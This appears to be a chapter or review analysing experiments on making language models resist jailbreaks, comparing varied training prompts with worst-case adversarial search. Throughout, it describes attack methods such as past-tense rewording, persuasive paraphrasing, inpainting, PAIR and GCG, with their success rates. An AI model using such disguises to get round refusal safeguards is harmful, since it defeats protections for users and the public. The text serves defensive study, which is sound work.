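The past tense is a simple example of a gap in training coverage. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used a language model to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, with up to 20 attempts per request. With GPT-4 as the judge, the success rate rose from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0% to 27% on Llama 3 8B. A single attempt on GPT-4o worked 57% of the time. A second judge model put the GPT-4o rate at 65% rather than 88%. The future tense worked less well, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude.

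R2D2 did worst of the eight models in the main test, with its attack success rate rising from 23% to 98%. Supporters of varied training data would expect this, because the search used to train R2D2 never rewords a request.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests written in the past tense. They fine-tuned it on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with the same short refusal, and tested it on the other 50 requests. To limit over-refusal, they mixed in ordinary conversations, from roughly 900 in one run to 19,000 in another. They measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

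| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Success rate of past-tense requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The 2% run is the most informative. Past-tense attacks succeeded 50 percentage points less often, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only three points, so a general tendency to refuse can't explain most of the improvement. The last three runs stopped nearly all the attacks, but the models refused more harmless requests than most developers would accept. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think more data could improve this trade-off.

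The experiment shows that a developer can fix a known gap with little effort. It provides little evidence about coverage in general, because the researchers varied neither the range nor the difficulty of the attack prompts. The test requests were new, but they used the same disguise as the training requests. The researchers did not test the fine-tuned models on any other kind of jailbreak, not even the future tense, and they did not train a model on the same number of undisguised requests for comparison.

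Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the gap to refusal examples that don't cover past-tense requests. They note that refusal training in English often carries over to other languages, and suggest this is because a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages but has to represent different tenses differently. If so, only some ways of disguising a request need their own training examples.

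The weakness persisted in 2025. In Wu and colleagues' tests for their TRIDENT dataset, past-tense rewording drew answers with the highest harm score 44% of the time from Llama 3.2 3B and 5% of the time from GPT-4o mini. The 2024 study had reported 83% for GPT-4o mini, but it used 20 attempts and scored answers differently, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

### A grid of topics and styles

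Patching one gap at a time requires someone to notice each gap. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) automated the search for gaps with a grid called an archive. Its ten rows are topics, such as fraud or self-harm, and its ten columns are styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds the strongest prompt found so far for that combination.

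The method fills the archive in small steps:

1. It picks an existing prompt at random and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's topic, then its style.
3. The method discards the result if it is too similar to the original prompt.
4. Otherwise the target model answers it, and a judge model compares that answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The prompt that drew the more harmful answer keeps the cell.

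Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives of attack prompts against Llama 2-chat 7B. After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in an archive worked on the model. They then fine-tuned it on refusals to the 1,200 prompts in 12 of the archives and tested it on the 300 prompts in the other three, where the success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. The success rate of PAIR, an attack not included in the training, fell from 14% to 0%. The fine-tuned model's scores on mathematics and general knowledge dropped by less than one point, and the helpfulness rating it received from a separate model fell only slightly. The researchers did not report a direct test of over-refusal.

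The 300 test prompts were new, but they came from the same generator, used the same topics and styles, and targeted the same original model. Running the whole method again on the fine-tuned model was a harder test, and 39% of the prompts in the resulting archive worked. Fine-tuning had therefore removed nearly all the weaknesses that the first round could find, but a second round found more. Supporters of worst-case search can cite this as a reason to refresh attacks during training, though 39% is still far below the earlier 92%. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds to help.

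Filling the archive involves a search for stronger attacks, even though the later fine-tuning uses a fixed set. The grid keeps the prompts varied while competition within each cell selects the strongest ones, and the experiment changed both variety and strength at once, so it can't separate their effects. It also had no control trained on plain harmful requests, so ordinary refusal training may account for some of the gain.

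When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the similarity check, 99% of the prompts in the archive worked, but the same effective prompts spread across many cells. A standard measure of overlap between the prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79. Fine-tuning one model on these stronger, more repetitive prompts and another on the weaker, more varied ones produced with the check would have shown whether strength or variety matters more, but the researchers used the comparison only to study the attacks.

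Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, reports that *Rainbow Teaming* helped evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

Search methods without an explicit grid can easily lose variety. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) reports that attacker models trained by reinforcement learning tend to settle on a few prompts or produce weak ones, even when rewarded for novelty. The study proposes a training method that produces varied and effective prompts. Models fine-tuned on these prompts resisted other attackers trained by reinforcement learning. Here too, the prompts were chosen for both variety and effectiveness.

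### The same requests with more disguises

Wu and colleagues tried to vary only the disguises. They made three versions of a set of harmful requests. One put every request in the past tense. Another used only ReNeLLM, a method that paraphrases a request, changes its structure or misspells words. The third mixed six methods: those two, ciphers, code, translation into less common languages, and personas. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each version and counted an attack as successful only if the answer received the highest harm score.

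| Test set | Before fine-tuning | Past tense only | ReNeLLM only | Six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 19% | 8% | 7% | 2% |
| XSTest, in the past tense | 41% | 12% | 20% | 3% |
| AdvBench, with personas | 44% | 49% | 36% | 9% |
| SC-Safety (Chinese) | 35% | 23% | 8% | 8% |
| StrongREJECT | 25% | 17% | 18% | 9% |
| DAN (human-written jailbreaks) | 49% | 30% | 26% | 20% |
| JailbreakV | 45% | 28% | 24% | 19% |

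The mixed version did best or tied for best on every test. It even beat the past-tense version on past-tense requests, which suggests that training on other disguises also helps against them. Training on the past tense alone gave no protection against personas.

Some of the mixed version's advantage comes from training on disguises used in the tests. Of the three versions, only the mixed one had personas in its training data, for example. On DAN and JailbreakV, which are closer to held-out attacks, it beat ReNeLLM by only five or six points.

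The ablation holds the requests constant but changes difficulty along with variety, which is a bigger problem for the comparison. In the mixed dataset, a disguised prompt replaced the original only if it got past Llama 3.1 8B, the same model the researchers later fine-tuned. They do not describe such a filter for the other two versions. In separate tests of the prompts as attacks on Llama 3 8B, the six methods used alone succeeded between 27% and 42% of the time. A random mixture should succeed about as often as their average, roughly 34%, but the mixed dataset succeeded 81% of the time. Wu and colleagues credit the diversity of tactics, but the filter is the more likely reason.

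Two further ablations vary the requests themselves. They use data without the disguises, so difficulty is less of a concern. In the first, Wu and colleagues compared 3,000 ordinary examples with 3,000 that had simpler vocabulary and 3,000 chosen for their similarity to each other. Averaged over seven test sets, attacks succeeded 27% of the time before fine-tuning, 19% after fine-tuning on either of the less varied sets, and 12% after fine-tuning on the ordinary set. Varied wording therefore helped even with the amount of data held constant, although one of the seven test sets came from the same source as the training data.

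In the second, they compared training on two categories of harm with training on all fourteen. Training on two worked slightly better for those categories and worse for the rest, as we would expect if examples help mostly with prompts similar to them.

### What a large dataset has to contain

Much larger datasets let researchers remove whole kinds of example. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 prompts and answers. To build it, researchers collected jailbreak tactics from real conversations with chatbots and grouped them into about 5,700 kinds. Language models then disguised each harmful request with two to seven tactics drawn at random. Filters removed prompts that were off topic or too mild, but did not check whether a prompt worked on the model being trained. WildJailbreak is therefore closer to pure variety than the previous two datasets, although its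 tactics came from prompts that had fooled a lightly trained model.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples and 200,000 from WildJailbreak. The safety data had four equal parts: plain harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and harmless prompts resembling each of these two types. They then repeated the training with some parts left out.

| Safety data | Plain harmful requests (HarmBench) | DAN jailbreaks | New WildJailbreak attacks | Disguised harmless prompts refused |
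|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Plain prompts only | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised prompts only | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Harmful prompts only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |

The first three columns give attack success rates. Training on plain requests taught the model to refuse plain requests but did much less against disguised ones, whereas in the *AttentionSwitch* experiments undisguised requests were enough. Training on disguised prompts alone left a sizeable weakness to plain requests, so at least in this model, neither kind of prompt can replace the other.

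Without harmless examples in its training data, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. It also resisted the DAN jailbreaks less well: 36.7% of them succeeded, compared with 14.0% when the training data included harmless examples. Perhaps the model had learned to recognize the style of WildJailbreak prompts instead of harmful intent, which didn't help it resist jailbreaks written by other people.

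Leaving out parts of the safety data apparently also made it smaller, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of composition from that of size. But size can't explain much of the pattern, because the version with only disguised prompts did nearly as well on DAN as the full version.

A separate experiment varied the amount of safety data. Adding 2,000 examples improved safety considerably, but it took up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general examples, to score above 95% on a measure that combines resisting attacks with answering harmless prompts. The larger samples also contained more combinations of tactics, so variety increased along with quantity.

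Later tests were less favourable to WildJailbreak. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on WildJailbreak and, for comparison, on their own dataset, ReSA. ReSA takes most of its requests from WildJailbreak but adds three more kinds of attack. It also trains the model to summarize the answer it would give and check that summary against a safety policy before replying. The table shows attack success rates, measured with Llama Guard, a safety classifier.

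| Attack | Original model | WildJailbreak | ReSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer (varied templates) | 86% | 6% | 4% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 48% | 2% | 1% |
| PAP (persuasive rewriting) | 35% | 24% | 3% |
| TAP (repeated rewriting) | 58% | 40% | 15% |
| ReNeLLM (rewriting and scenarios) | 34% | 32% | 12% |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | 74% | 67% | 30% |

Training on WildJailbreak stopped nearly all attempts using the two attacks that wrap a request in a template or story, but barely affected PAIR and ReNeLLM. So even training on thousands of kinds of tactics gave little protection against an attacker who keeps rewriting a request in response to the model's answers. Training on ReSA worked much better, and the resulting model also answered slightly more harmless prompts than the original. But three of ReSA's six results in the table are for attacks in its training data. ReSA also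 trains the model to check its intended answer, which can reveal harm even when the request hides its purpose, so the improvement may not come from varied prompts alone.

### Separating variety from quantity

In one of two ablations, Cao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on random samples of ReSA. The model was about as safe with 500 examples as with all 80,000, although they trained it on the small samples for 15 passes instead of two. Random sampling reduces the number of examples but keeps most of the variety. Based on the dataset's proportions, 500 examples would include about 94 harmful prompts with WildJailbreak disguises, 25 made with PAP, 21 with PAIR and two with GPTFuzzer. PAP and PAIR-style prompts also appeared in the test, so DeepInception was the only held-out attack.

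The other ablation removed PAIR, PAP and GPTFuzzer from the training data, leaving 63,000 examples. The full dataset gave better protection against TAP and ReNeLLM, which neither version contained. The removal reduced both the size and the variety of the data, but if 500 examples can do nearly as well as 80,000, losing 17,000 is unlikely to matter much in itself. The missing kinds of attack are therefore the better explanation. However, TAP is closely related to PAIR, and ReSA included only the ten most effective GPTFuzzer templates, so the ablation didn't fully control for the novelty of the test attacks or the difficulty of the training attacks.

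A larger set of experiments found the opposite. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, built a dataset called Egida from 2,949 harmful requests and about 20 styles of attack. They used preference training on four Llama and Qwen models, varying the number of training examples, attack styles (from one to twelve) and topics (from one to six). Each model trained only on prompts that had already drawn an unsafe answer from it, which kept difficulty more even than in the TRIDENT comparison. The test used only topics and styles absent from training.

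Training on more examples reduced attack success by 10 to 30 points. For three of the four models, most of that reduction came from the first 2,000 examples. Adding more styles or topics helped in some cases, but not significantly. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues conclude that variety is useful but not fundamental.

This is the best evidence against coverage among the studies of fixed data, because the held-out attacks actually differ from the training ones. But the test attacks mostly wrap a request in a ready-made template, a kind of attack that WildJailbreak training also handled easily. Variety might matter more against attacks that rewrite the request, such as PAIR. The automatic judge also agreed with human raters only 78% of the time, so its errors could have hidden a modest effect.

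Training on more examples could also make models refuse harmless requests. Llama 3.1 70B refused more than 20% of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests after training on nearly 4,000 examples. In a further test, Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 35% of such requests after 50,000 examples, and 70% of a harder set, while Qwen 2.5 72B hardly changed. The WildJailbreak dataset had avoided this problem by including harmless prompts. But Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing safe examples into the training, so the right remedy may depend on the training method.

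The quality of training examples can affect safety even when their number is fixed. In *STAR-1* (2025), two reasoning models trained on 1,000 high-scoring examples had average safety scores of 90.3 and 93.3, compared with 76.0 and 83.9 when trained on 1,000 medium-scoring ones. A comparison of datasets that ignores quality could easily attribute a gain to variety when it came from better examples.

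Variety can also come from the answers. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes sampling many harmful answers from a model and training it against them. This cut attack success from 75% to 36% with ordinary random sampling, to 24% with a method designed to find more varied answers, and to 41% with another alternative sampling method. The study attributes the 24% method's advantage to covering more distinct failures. This fits Akhondzadeh and colleagues' argument that training against one fixed harmful answer leaves a model with many other ways to comply.

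### How far one model's results carry over

Most of these ablations use one or two models, and the prompts that work on one may not work on another. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models on 25 mixtures of pretraining data. They used several random seeds, which control the randomness in training, and gave every model the same safety data. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each jailbreak.

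These rates correlated at 0.984 between two models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the seed for safety training. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the pretraining seed changed but the data stayed the same, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the data changed too. Among 91 attack templates, the most effective one was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs.

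The first figure suggests that chance in fine-tuning adds little noise to ablations that start from a single base model. But the others suggest that the disguises a developer most needs to add will differ between models, even models with the same training data. Prompts selected because they beat one model, as in *Rainbow Teaming* and TRIDENT, may therefore miss the worst gaps in another. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that the most successful attack styles also differed between much larger models, even within a family.

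## Language-model experiments that vary both data and search

Chat models trained with both varied prompts and a worst-case search resist a mixed set of attacks far better than models trained with only one of the two. Part of this advantage comes from the scoring. If a request counts as a failure whenever any attack succeeds, fixing one weakness barely improves the score while another remains. But in some experiments the combination also did unexpectedly well against a single attack, which is better evidence that varied data and search make each other more effective.

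### Four versions of one model

Hu and colleagues compared four versions of Llama 3 8B. The first is Meta's original chat model. They trained the second with continuous adversarial training (CAT), Xhonneux and colleagues' embedding-space search, and the third on prompts generated by a diffusion language model, without a search. For the fourth, they combined the two by running the search on the generated prompts, which they call distributional adversarial training (DAT).

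They attacked each version with 100 harmful requests. In the "any attack" row, a request counts as a failure if at least one of the five attacks got a harmful answer. XSTest is a set of harmless requests that sound risky, so a higher score in the last row is better.

| Test | Original model | Search only (CAT) | Varied data only | Both (DAT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 99% | 0% | 88% | 0% |
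| Inpainting | 98% | 88% | 23% | 32% |
| GCG | 39% | 4% | 20% | 8% |
| PAIR | 30% | 13% | 13% | 8% |
| Undisguised request, asked 1,000 times | 33% | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Any attack | 100% | 88% | 88% | 36% |
| XSTest requests answered | 66.0% | 46.4% | 53.6% | 46.4% |

The search stopped Best-of-N completely and the generated prompts worked well against inpainting, but each did little against the other attack. This is roughly what one would expect from Hu and colleagues' distinction between model-specific and data-specific attacks. Over-refusal doesn't explain DAT's advantage over CAT, because both versions answered the same share of XSTest requests.

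### Adding up the separate gains

Search alone lowered the any-attack rate by 12 points, and so did varied data alone. If the two gains had been additive, the combined model would have had a rate of 76%. Its actual rate was 36%, 40 points lower.

A gap this large can arise even if varied data and search don't make each other more effective. Suppose there are only two attacks, and each works on every request. Search stops only the first, and varied data stops only the second. With search or varied data alone, one attack still works every time, so the any-attack rate stays at 100%. Adding the separate gains would therefore predict 100% with both, but the rate falls to zero because together they stop both attacks.

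The real results are close to this example. In the first three versions, the any-attack rate is within one percentage point of the success rate of the most successful single attack. A developer can therefore lower the any-attack rate only by fixing the worst remaining weakness. Each ingredient alone left one attack with an 88% success rate.

There is no sign in the individual attacks that search and varied data strengthen each other. If their reductions in attack success added up, the combined model's success rate for inpainting would be 13%, but it was 32%. For the other four attacks, adding the reductions would put the rate below zero, so they had to overlap. The average success rate over all five attacks was 59.8% for the original model, 21.0% with search, 29.6% with varied data and 10.0% with both. If search and varied data each removed a fixed proportion of the successes regardless of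 the other, the combined average would be 10.4%, almost exactly what Hu and colleagues found.

The calculation should also use a different baseline, a no-attack control trained on the original prompts. The original model had no additional refusal training, whereas the other three did, so each separate gain includes any benefit of refusal training alone, and adding the gains counts that benefit twice. If the control's any-attack rate were 95%, the prediction would rise to 88 + 88 − 95 = 81%. The correction could be much larger for single attacks, and some of the apparent overlap might disappear.

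Rates near 100% also hide improvements. Best-of-N and inpainting each made about 1,000 attempts per request, and one success was enough. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025), which introduced the inpainting attack, gives the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts as

$$1-(1-a)^N,$$

where $a$ is the chance that a single attempt works. If $a$ were the same for every request, the original model's 98% would mean that 0.38% of inpainting prompts worked, and the 88% after search would mean 0.21%. The search would then have nearly halved the chance of success per prompt, even though the headline rate fell by only ten points. Requests differ in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative.

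### What remains without the inpainting test

DAT trained on prompts from the same kind of generator that produces the inpainting test prompts, so inpainting isn't a held-out attack for DAT, even though the test requests come from a different benchmark. CAT has not trained on this kind of prompt.

Excluding the inpainting attack, DAT is not clearly more robust than CAT on Llama. The any-attack rate for the other four attacks must lie between the highest single rate and the sum of all four, which is 13% to 17% for CAT and 8% to 18% for DAT. Training on varied data alone still gives a rate of 88% because of the Best-of-N attack.

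DAT did better on Qwen 2.5 14B, a larger model. Inpainting succeeded 92% of the time after CAT and 14% after DAT. Without inpainting, the any-attack rate is between 14% and 34% for CAT and between 5% and 8% for DAT, so the generated prompts seem to have helped against other attacks too. But DAT's search took 40 steps on this model and CAT's took 20, and the DAT model answered 46.4% of XSTest requests, compared with 54.4% for the CAT model. No version of Qwen was trained on varied data alone.

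The Llama comparison isn't fully controlled either. Hu and colleagues say they gave all the trained models the same number of updates and the same optimizer settings, but they list CAT with twice DAT's learning rate and batch size, and with less weight on preserving the model's ordinary behaviour.

DAT also had a small advantage in a later comparison without inpainting. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, compared DAT with a latent-space search aimed at a fixed harmful answer, using three models and seven attacks. DAT had the lower average harm score in 19 of the 21 cases, mostly by less than two points on a 100-point scale. All three models also refused fewer harmless requests with DAT. The two methods perturb different parts of the model, so the varied prompts may not explain the whole difference.

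Resisting inpainting is valuable in itself, because the attack works well on many models. In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, it succeeded on 98% of requests to a Llama model with latent adversarial training and 53% of requests to GPT-5, without access to either model when generating the prompts. The paper also mentions follow-up research in which training the generator to produce more harmful results made the attack stronger. Hu and colleagues' test used ready-made prompts not tailored to DAT, so a determined attacker may succeed more than 32% of the time.

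### Which generated prompts help

Hu and colleagues also varied the number of generated prompts for each harmful behaviour while keeping the search in place. Inpainting succeeded 54% of the time with one prompt per behaviour and 22% with sixteen. The models answered about 40% of XSTest requests throughout. Inpainting succeeded 32% of the time against the main DAT model, which also trained on sixteen prompts, but that model answered slightly more harmless requests.

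Even the single-prompt version, at 88%, did much better than CAT, so the kind of prompt probably matters as well as the number. Adding more prompts brought another large improvement. This is good evidence that varied data improves robustness beyond what the search achieves alone, at least against attacks similar to that data.

In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues started with 1,000 generated prompts for each behaviour. They trained one model on the sixteen that worked best against the original Llama model and another on the sixteen that worked worst. When both models answered harmless requests at the same rate, the first resisted inpainting on 78% of test requests and the second on 39%. Training on a single effective prompt per behaviour gave 46%, better than training on sixteen ineffective ones.

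Hu and colleagues conclude that the generator has to capture the prompts that lead to harm. But the effective and ineffective prompts came from the same generator, and the researchers separated them only by whether they succeeded against the model they were about to train. The result fits the worst-case view at least as well, since the harder examples taught the model more. It is also possible that many of the ineffective prompts weren't harmful requests, in which case they added little coverage.

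The same filter adds some worst-case selection to the "varied data only" version. If the scores followed a bell curve, that version's prompts would score, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Its success against inpainting therefore can't be credited to variety alone. Training a model on sixteen prompts drawn at random from the 1,000 would have separated the effect of variety from that of difficulty much better.

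### Starting the search from a paraphrase

In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) used the same embedding search but varied the data differently, by having a language model rewrite harmful requests with one of 40 persuasion strategies. They drew the strategies at random, so they probably selected less for difficulty than Hu and colleagues, who filtered their prompts.

They combined paraphrases and search in two ways. Let $R(x)$ be the set of paraphrases of a request $x$, and let $B$ be the set of small embedding changes the search may make. The simpler method, DualAT, trains on paraphrases without a search in some batches and on searched changes to the original request in others. Its perturbation set is

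$$R(x)\cup(x+B).$$

The main method, MixAT, searches around the paraphrases themselves, so its set is

$$R(x)+B=\{x'+\delta : x'\in R(x),\ \delta\in B\}.$$

By default, half of MixAT's batches still start from the original request. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on 40 harmful requests. TAP, like PAIR, repeatedly rewrites a request.

| Test | Original model | Search only | Paraphrases only | DualAT | MixAT |
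|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive paraphrases | 45% | 30% | 2.5% | 10% | 0% |
| PAIR | 67.5% | 70% | 22.5% | 25% | 2.5% |
| TAP | 47.5% | 47.5% | 15% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| GCG | 47.5% | 7.5% | 52.5% | 20% | 22.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 82.5% | 5% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Any attack | 90% | 82.5% | 70% | 37.5% | 25% |
| XSTest requests answered | 98% | 48.4% | 84.4% | 32.8% | 40% |

The any-attack rates show the same pattern as Hu and colleagues' results. If the separate gains added up, the rate would be 62.5%, far above the rate for either combined method. Search and paraphrases again protect against different attacks, so the scoring could account for much of this gap.

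Search alone gave no protection against the PAIR attack, and paraphrases alone reduced its success rate to 22.5%. Adding the two effects predicts a 25% success rate, which is what DualAT achieved. MixAT reduced it to 2.5%. Combining search and paraphrases therefore worked much better when the search started from the paraphrase, as in MixAT. Over-refusal doesn't explain MixAT's lead over DualAT, because DualAT answered fewer harmless requests.

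Larger models show the same effect. For PAIR, adding the gains predicts a rate of 40% on Qwen 2.5 14B and 60% on Qwen 2.5 32B, but MixAT's rates were 7.5% and 2.5%. This is the best evidence in these experiments that data and search strengthen each other. It isn't conclusive, because PAIR also makes up to 60 attempts per request here and needs only one success. Paraphrases could block some of its rewrites and search could block others, which would produce the same kind of gap within a single attack.

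A plausible explanation for the effect is that searching around paraphrases covers many wordings and the small variations around each, which is closer to what a rewriting attack explores. A search around the original request never reaches a reworded one, and training on a paraphrase alone covers one new wording but not the small variations around it.

Experiments on Zephyr, an older seven-billion-parameter model, allow a closer comparison. Dékány and colleagues varied the share of batches that start from a paraphrase, from none to all. All the trained models in this table made two passes through the data.

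| Training | Any attack | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 98.8% |
| Search from original requests | 75% | 45.6% |
| Paraphrases without search | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Search from paraphrases | 12.5% | 93.6% |

The last two rows differ mainly in whether the search is on, and those two models answered almost the same share of harmless requests. Turning on the search cut the any-attack rate by 65 points. The second and fourth rows show that changing the starting prompts had about as large an effect. MixAT also did better than DualAT at nine of the ten paraphrase shares tested.

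The exact figures are uncertain, so the close match in the last two rows may be partly luck. When Dékány and colleagues repeated the attacks on one search-trained Zephyr model, PAIR's success rate was 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0%. MixAT's any-attack rate was much steadier, but the share of XSTest requests it answered ranged from 62.8% to 88.4% across three training runs.

They also tested the effect of refresh by computing all the training attacks against the starting model. On Llama, the any-attack rate rose from 25% to 55%, though this version also answered more harmless requests. On Zephyr, it rose from 15% to 25%, and the share of harmless requests answered barely changed. Varied attacks are therefore more useful when they are updated as the model changes, although the Zephyr difference is only four requests.

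MixAT's low rates also depend on which attacks are in the test. A version trained partly on GCG examples had an any-attack rate of 15% on Llama in Dékány and colleagues' tests, but 77% in Hu and colleagues' tests, almost entirely because of inpainting. A simple explanation is that training on persuasive paraphrases doesn't protect a model from a very different style of natural prompt. Hu and colleagues instead suggest that MixAT relies on model-specific attacks such as GCG, which seems doubtful because GCG examples made up only 10% of this version's training mix, while paraphrases made up 45%.

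### A search for many directions

Chen and colleagues left the prompts alone and made the search itself more varied. Earlier latent-space methods usually look for one perturbation at a time, often aimed at a fixed harmful answer. They argue that this exposes the model to too few kinds of failure. Their method searches for 64 perturbations together:

1. It starts with 64 random directions, all of the same length, and adds each one in turn to the activations at layer 10.
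2. It measures how each direction shifts the activations at layer 20, and averages that shift over eight harmful requests.
3. It puts the 64 average shifts side by side in a matrix $C$ and adjusts the directions to increase the matrix's nuclear norm.

The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how far the matrix stretches space along different perpendicular axes. If $c_k$ is the average shift from direction $k$, then

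$$\|C\|_*=\sum_i \sigma_i\le\sum_{k=1}^{64}\|c_k\|,$$

and the two sides are equal only if all the shifts are perpendicular. The search can therefore raise the norm by making the shifts larger or by making them less alike. For example, two identical shifts of length 3 give a nuclear norm of $3\sqrt2\approx4.2$, while two perpendicular shifts of length 3 give 6.

Because $c_k$ is averaged over requests, it is short if a direction shifts the activations differently for each request and the shifts partly cancel. The search therefore also favours directions with a strong, consistent effect on many requests. Chen and colleagues then train the model to refuse harmful requests under all these directions, while keeping its original answers to harmless ones. They repeat the search from new random directions in every round.

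Their objective is to find large changes in how the model processes a request. Since the model normally refuses harmful requests, a large change will often make it comply. The objective contains neither a harmful answer nor the model's loss, so this isn't inner maximization in the strict sense.

### Diversity within the search

To find out what made the method work, Chen and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen 2.5 7B. The "no-steer" version learned to refuse harmful requests without any perturbations. The second used a single direction aimed at a fixed harmful answer. The third used all 512 directions from a larger search, and the fourth used only the 64 most dissimilar of them.

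The version without steering learned its training data fastest but was the easiest to attack. Using a single direction helped somewhat, and the two versions with many directions were much more robust. The 64 dissimilar directions worked as well as all 512. Chen and colleagues call this causal evidence that the range of behaviours matters more than the number of directions.

The experiment shows that 512 directions are unnecessary, but it doesn't show that 64 are enough because they are dissimilar. It didn't test 64 similar directions, or 64 picked at random from the 512. In a separate test of 16 to 512 directions, most of the improvement appeared by 64, so almost any 64 directions from this search might be enough. The single-direction version also differs in more than diversity, because its search aimed at a particular answer.

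The result also does not show that diversity can replace search, because both successful versions used directions found with the current model's gradients, and the version with no perturbations did worst. All four versions were trained on the same kinds of prompt, so they covered the same kinds of harmful input. They differed in the range of internal failures that the search found.

A record of one search shows why random variety would probably not be enough. Effective rank measures how evenly the shifts spread over different directions. It ranges from 1, when all the shifts point the same way, to 64, when they are perpendicular to one another and equally long. The last column measures how many different kinds of harmful answer the directions produced.

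| Search step | Effective rank | Harmful answers | Variety of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random directions) | 55.4 | 17% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 22.1 | 30% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 72% | 0.60 |
| 9 | 42.3 | 67% | 0.70 |

The random directions were the most varied inside the model, but they rarely produced harmful answers, and the few they produced were similar. The search reduced the internal variety but greatly increased the variety of harmful answers. A developer who wants to expose a model to many different failures therefore needs perturbations that cause failures. Chen and colleagues did not train a model on the random directions, so it is unknown how much robustness these would give.

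Variety within the search can apparently make up for some gaps in the training prompts. One of the seven attacks hides requests in code, and none of the older methods weakened it much. On Qwen, the attack's average harm score was 23.3 for the original model, 19.9 after training with a single-target search, 19.4 after DAT and 6.3 after Chen and colleagues' method. The other two models showed similar drops. Chen and colleagues also found that some of the directions from their search made the model answer in code, although the training requests were simple and direct.

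The advantage over DAT was smaller against TAP, at 11.6 compared with 12.7 on Qwen. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations explore only straight-line changes near the model's usual activations, while real jailbreaks probably vary in more complicated ways. Varied prompts may still help against rewritten requests. Running this search on paraphrases, as MixAT does with its simpler search, would test that.

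*Steering Beyond the Support* describes a related defence that also searches for varied jailbroken activations without using any known jailbreaks. It trains a separate steering mechanism to push these activations back towards refusal, while leaving the chat model's answers to harmless requests largely unchanged. Across three models and six families of jailbreak, attack success rates were mostly below 5%. During training, the activations found by the search came to cover more of the space that real jailbreaks occupy, which the researchers think helps explain the growing robustness.

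## Attackers that learn during training

A developer can train one language model to write attacks on another, then train the second model to refuse them. The attacker searches for prompts that work, as worst-case optimization requires, but every prompt it finds is also new training data. In the fairest comparison, prompts from an attacker whose target kept changing protected models much better than the same number of prompts from attackers with a fixed target, apparently because they were more varied. If so, the repeated search helped by making the training data more varied.

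Training usually alternates between the attacker and the target. The attacker learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is a judge model's score for how harmful the target's answer is. After a while, the developer trains the target to refuse the prompts that succeeded, then trains the attacker against the updated target. The attacker doesn't need the target's gradients, and it can rewrite a request completely.

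### Why a learned attacker repeats itself

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the attacker writes prompt $x$, and $r(x)$ the reward for that prompt. An attacker that only maximizes reward tries to raise

$$\sum_x p(x)\,r(x).$$

The attacker's expected reward is a weighted average of the rewards for its prompts, so it can't exceed the largest one. The attacker reaches that maximum by writing the best prompt every time, and adding a second attack that works equally well doesn't raise the expected reward.

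Training also favours attacks that the attacker already writes often. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each update changes a prompt's underlying score in proportion to $p(x)\,(r(x)-\bar r)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability that the attacker writes the prompt, $r(x)$ is the prompt's reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward. Suppose two attacks both earn 0.9 when the average is 0.5, but the attacker writes one 10% of the time and the other 1%. The change is proportional to 0.04 for the common attack and 0.004 for the rare one, so an attack found early by chance can crowd out an equally good one.

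In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an attacker trained against a fixed model used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, even though it started from varied requests. When the defending model learned at the same time, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

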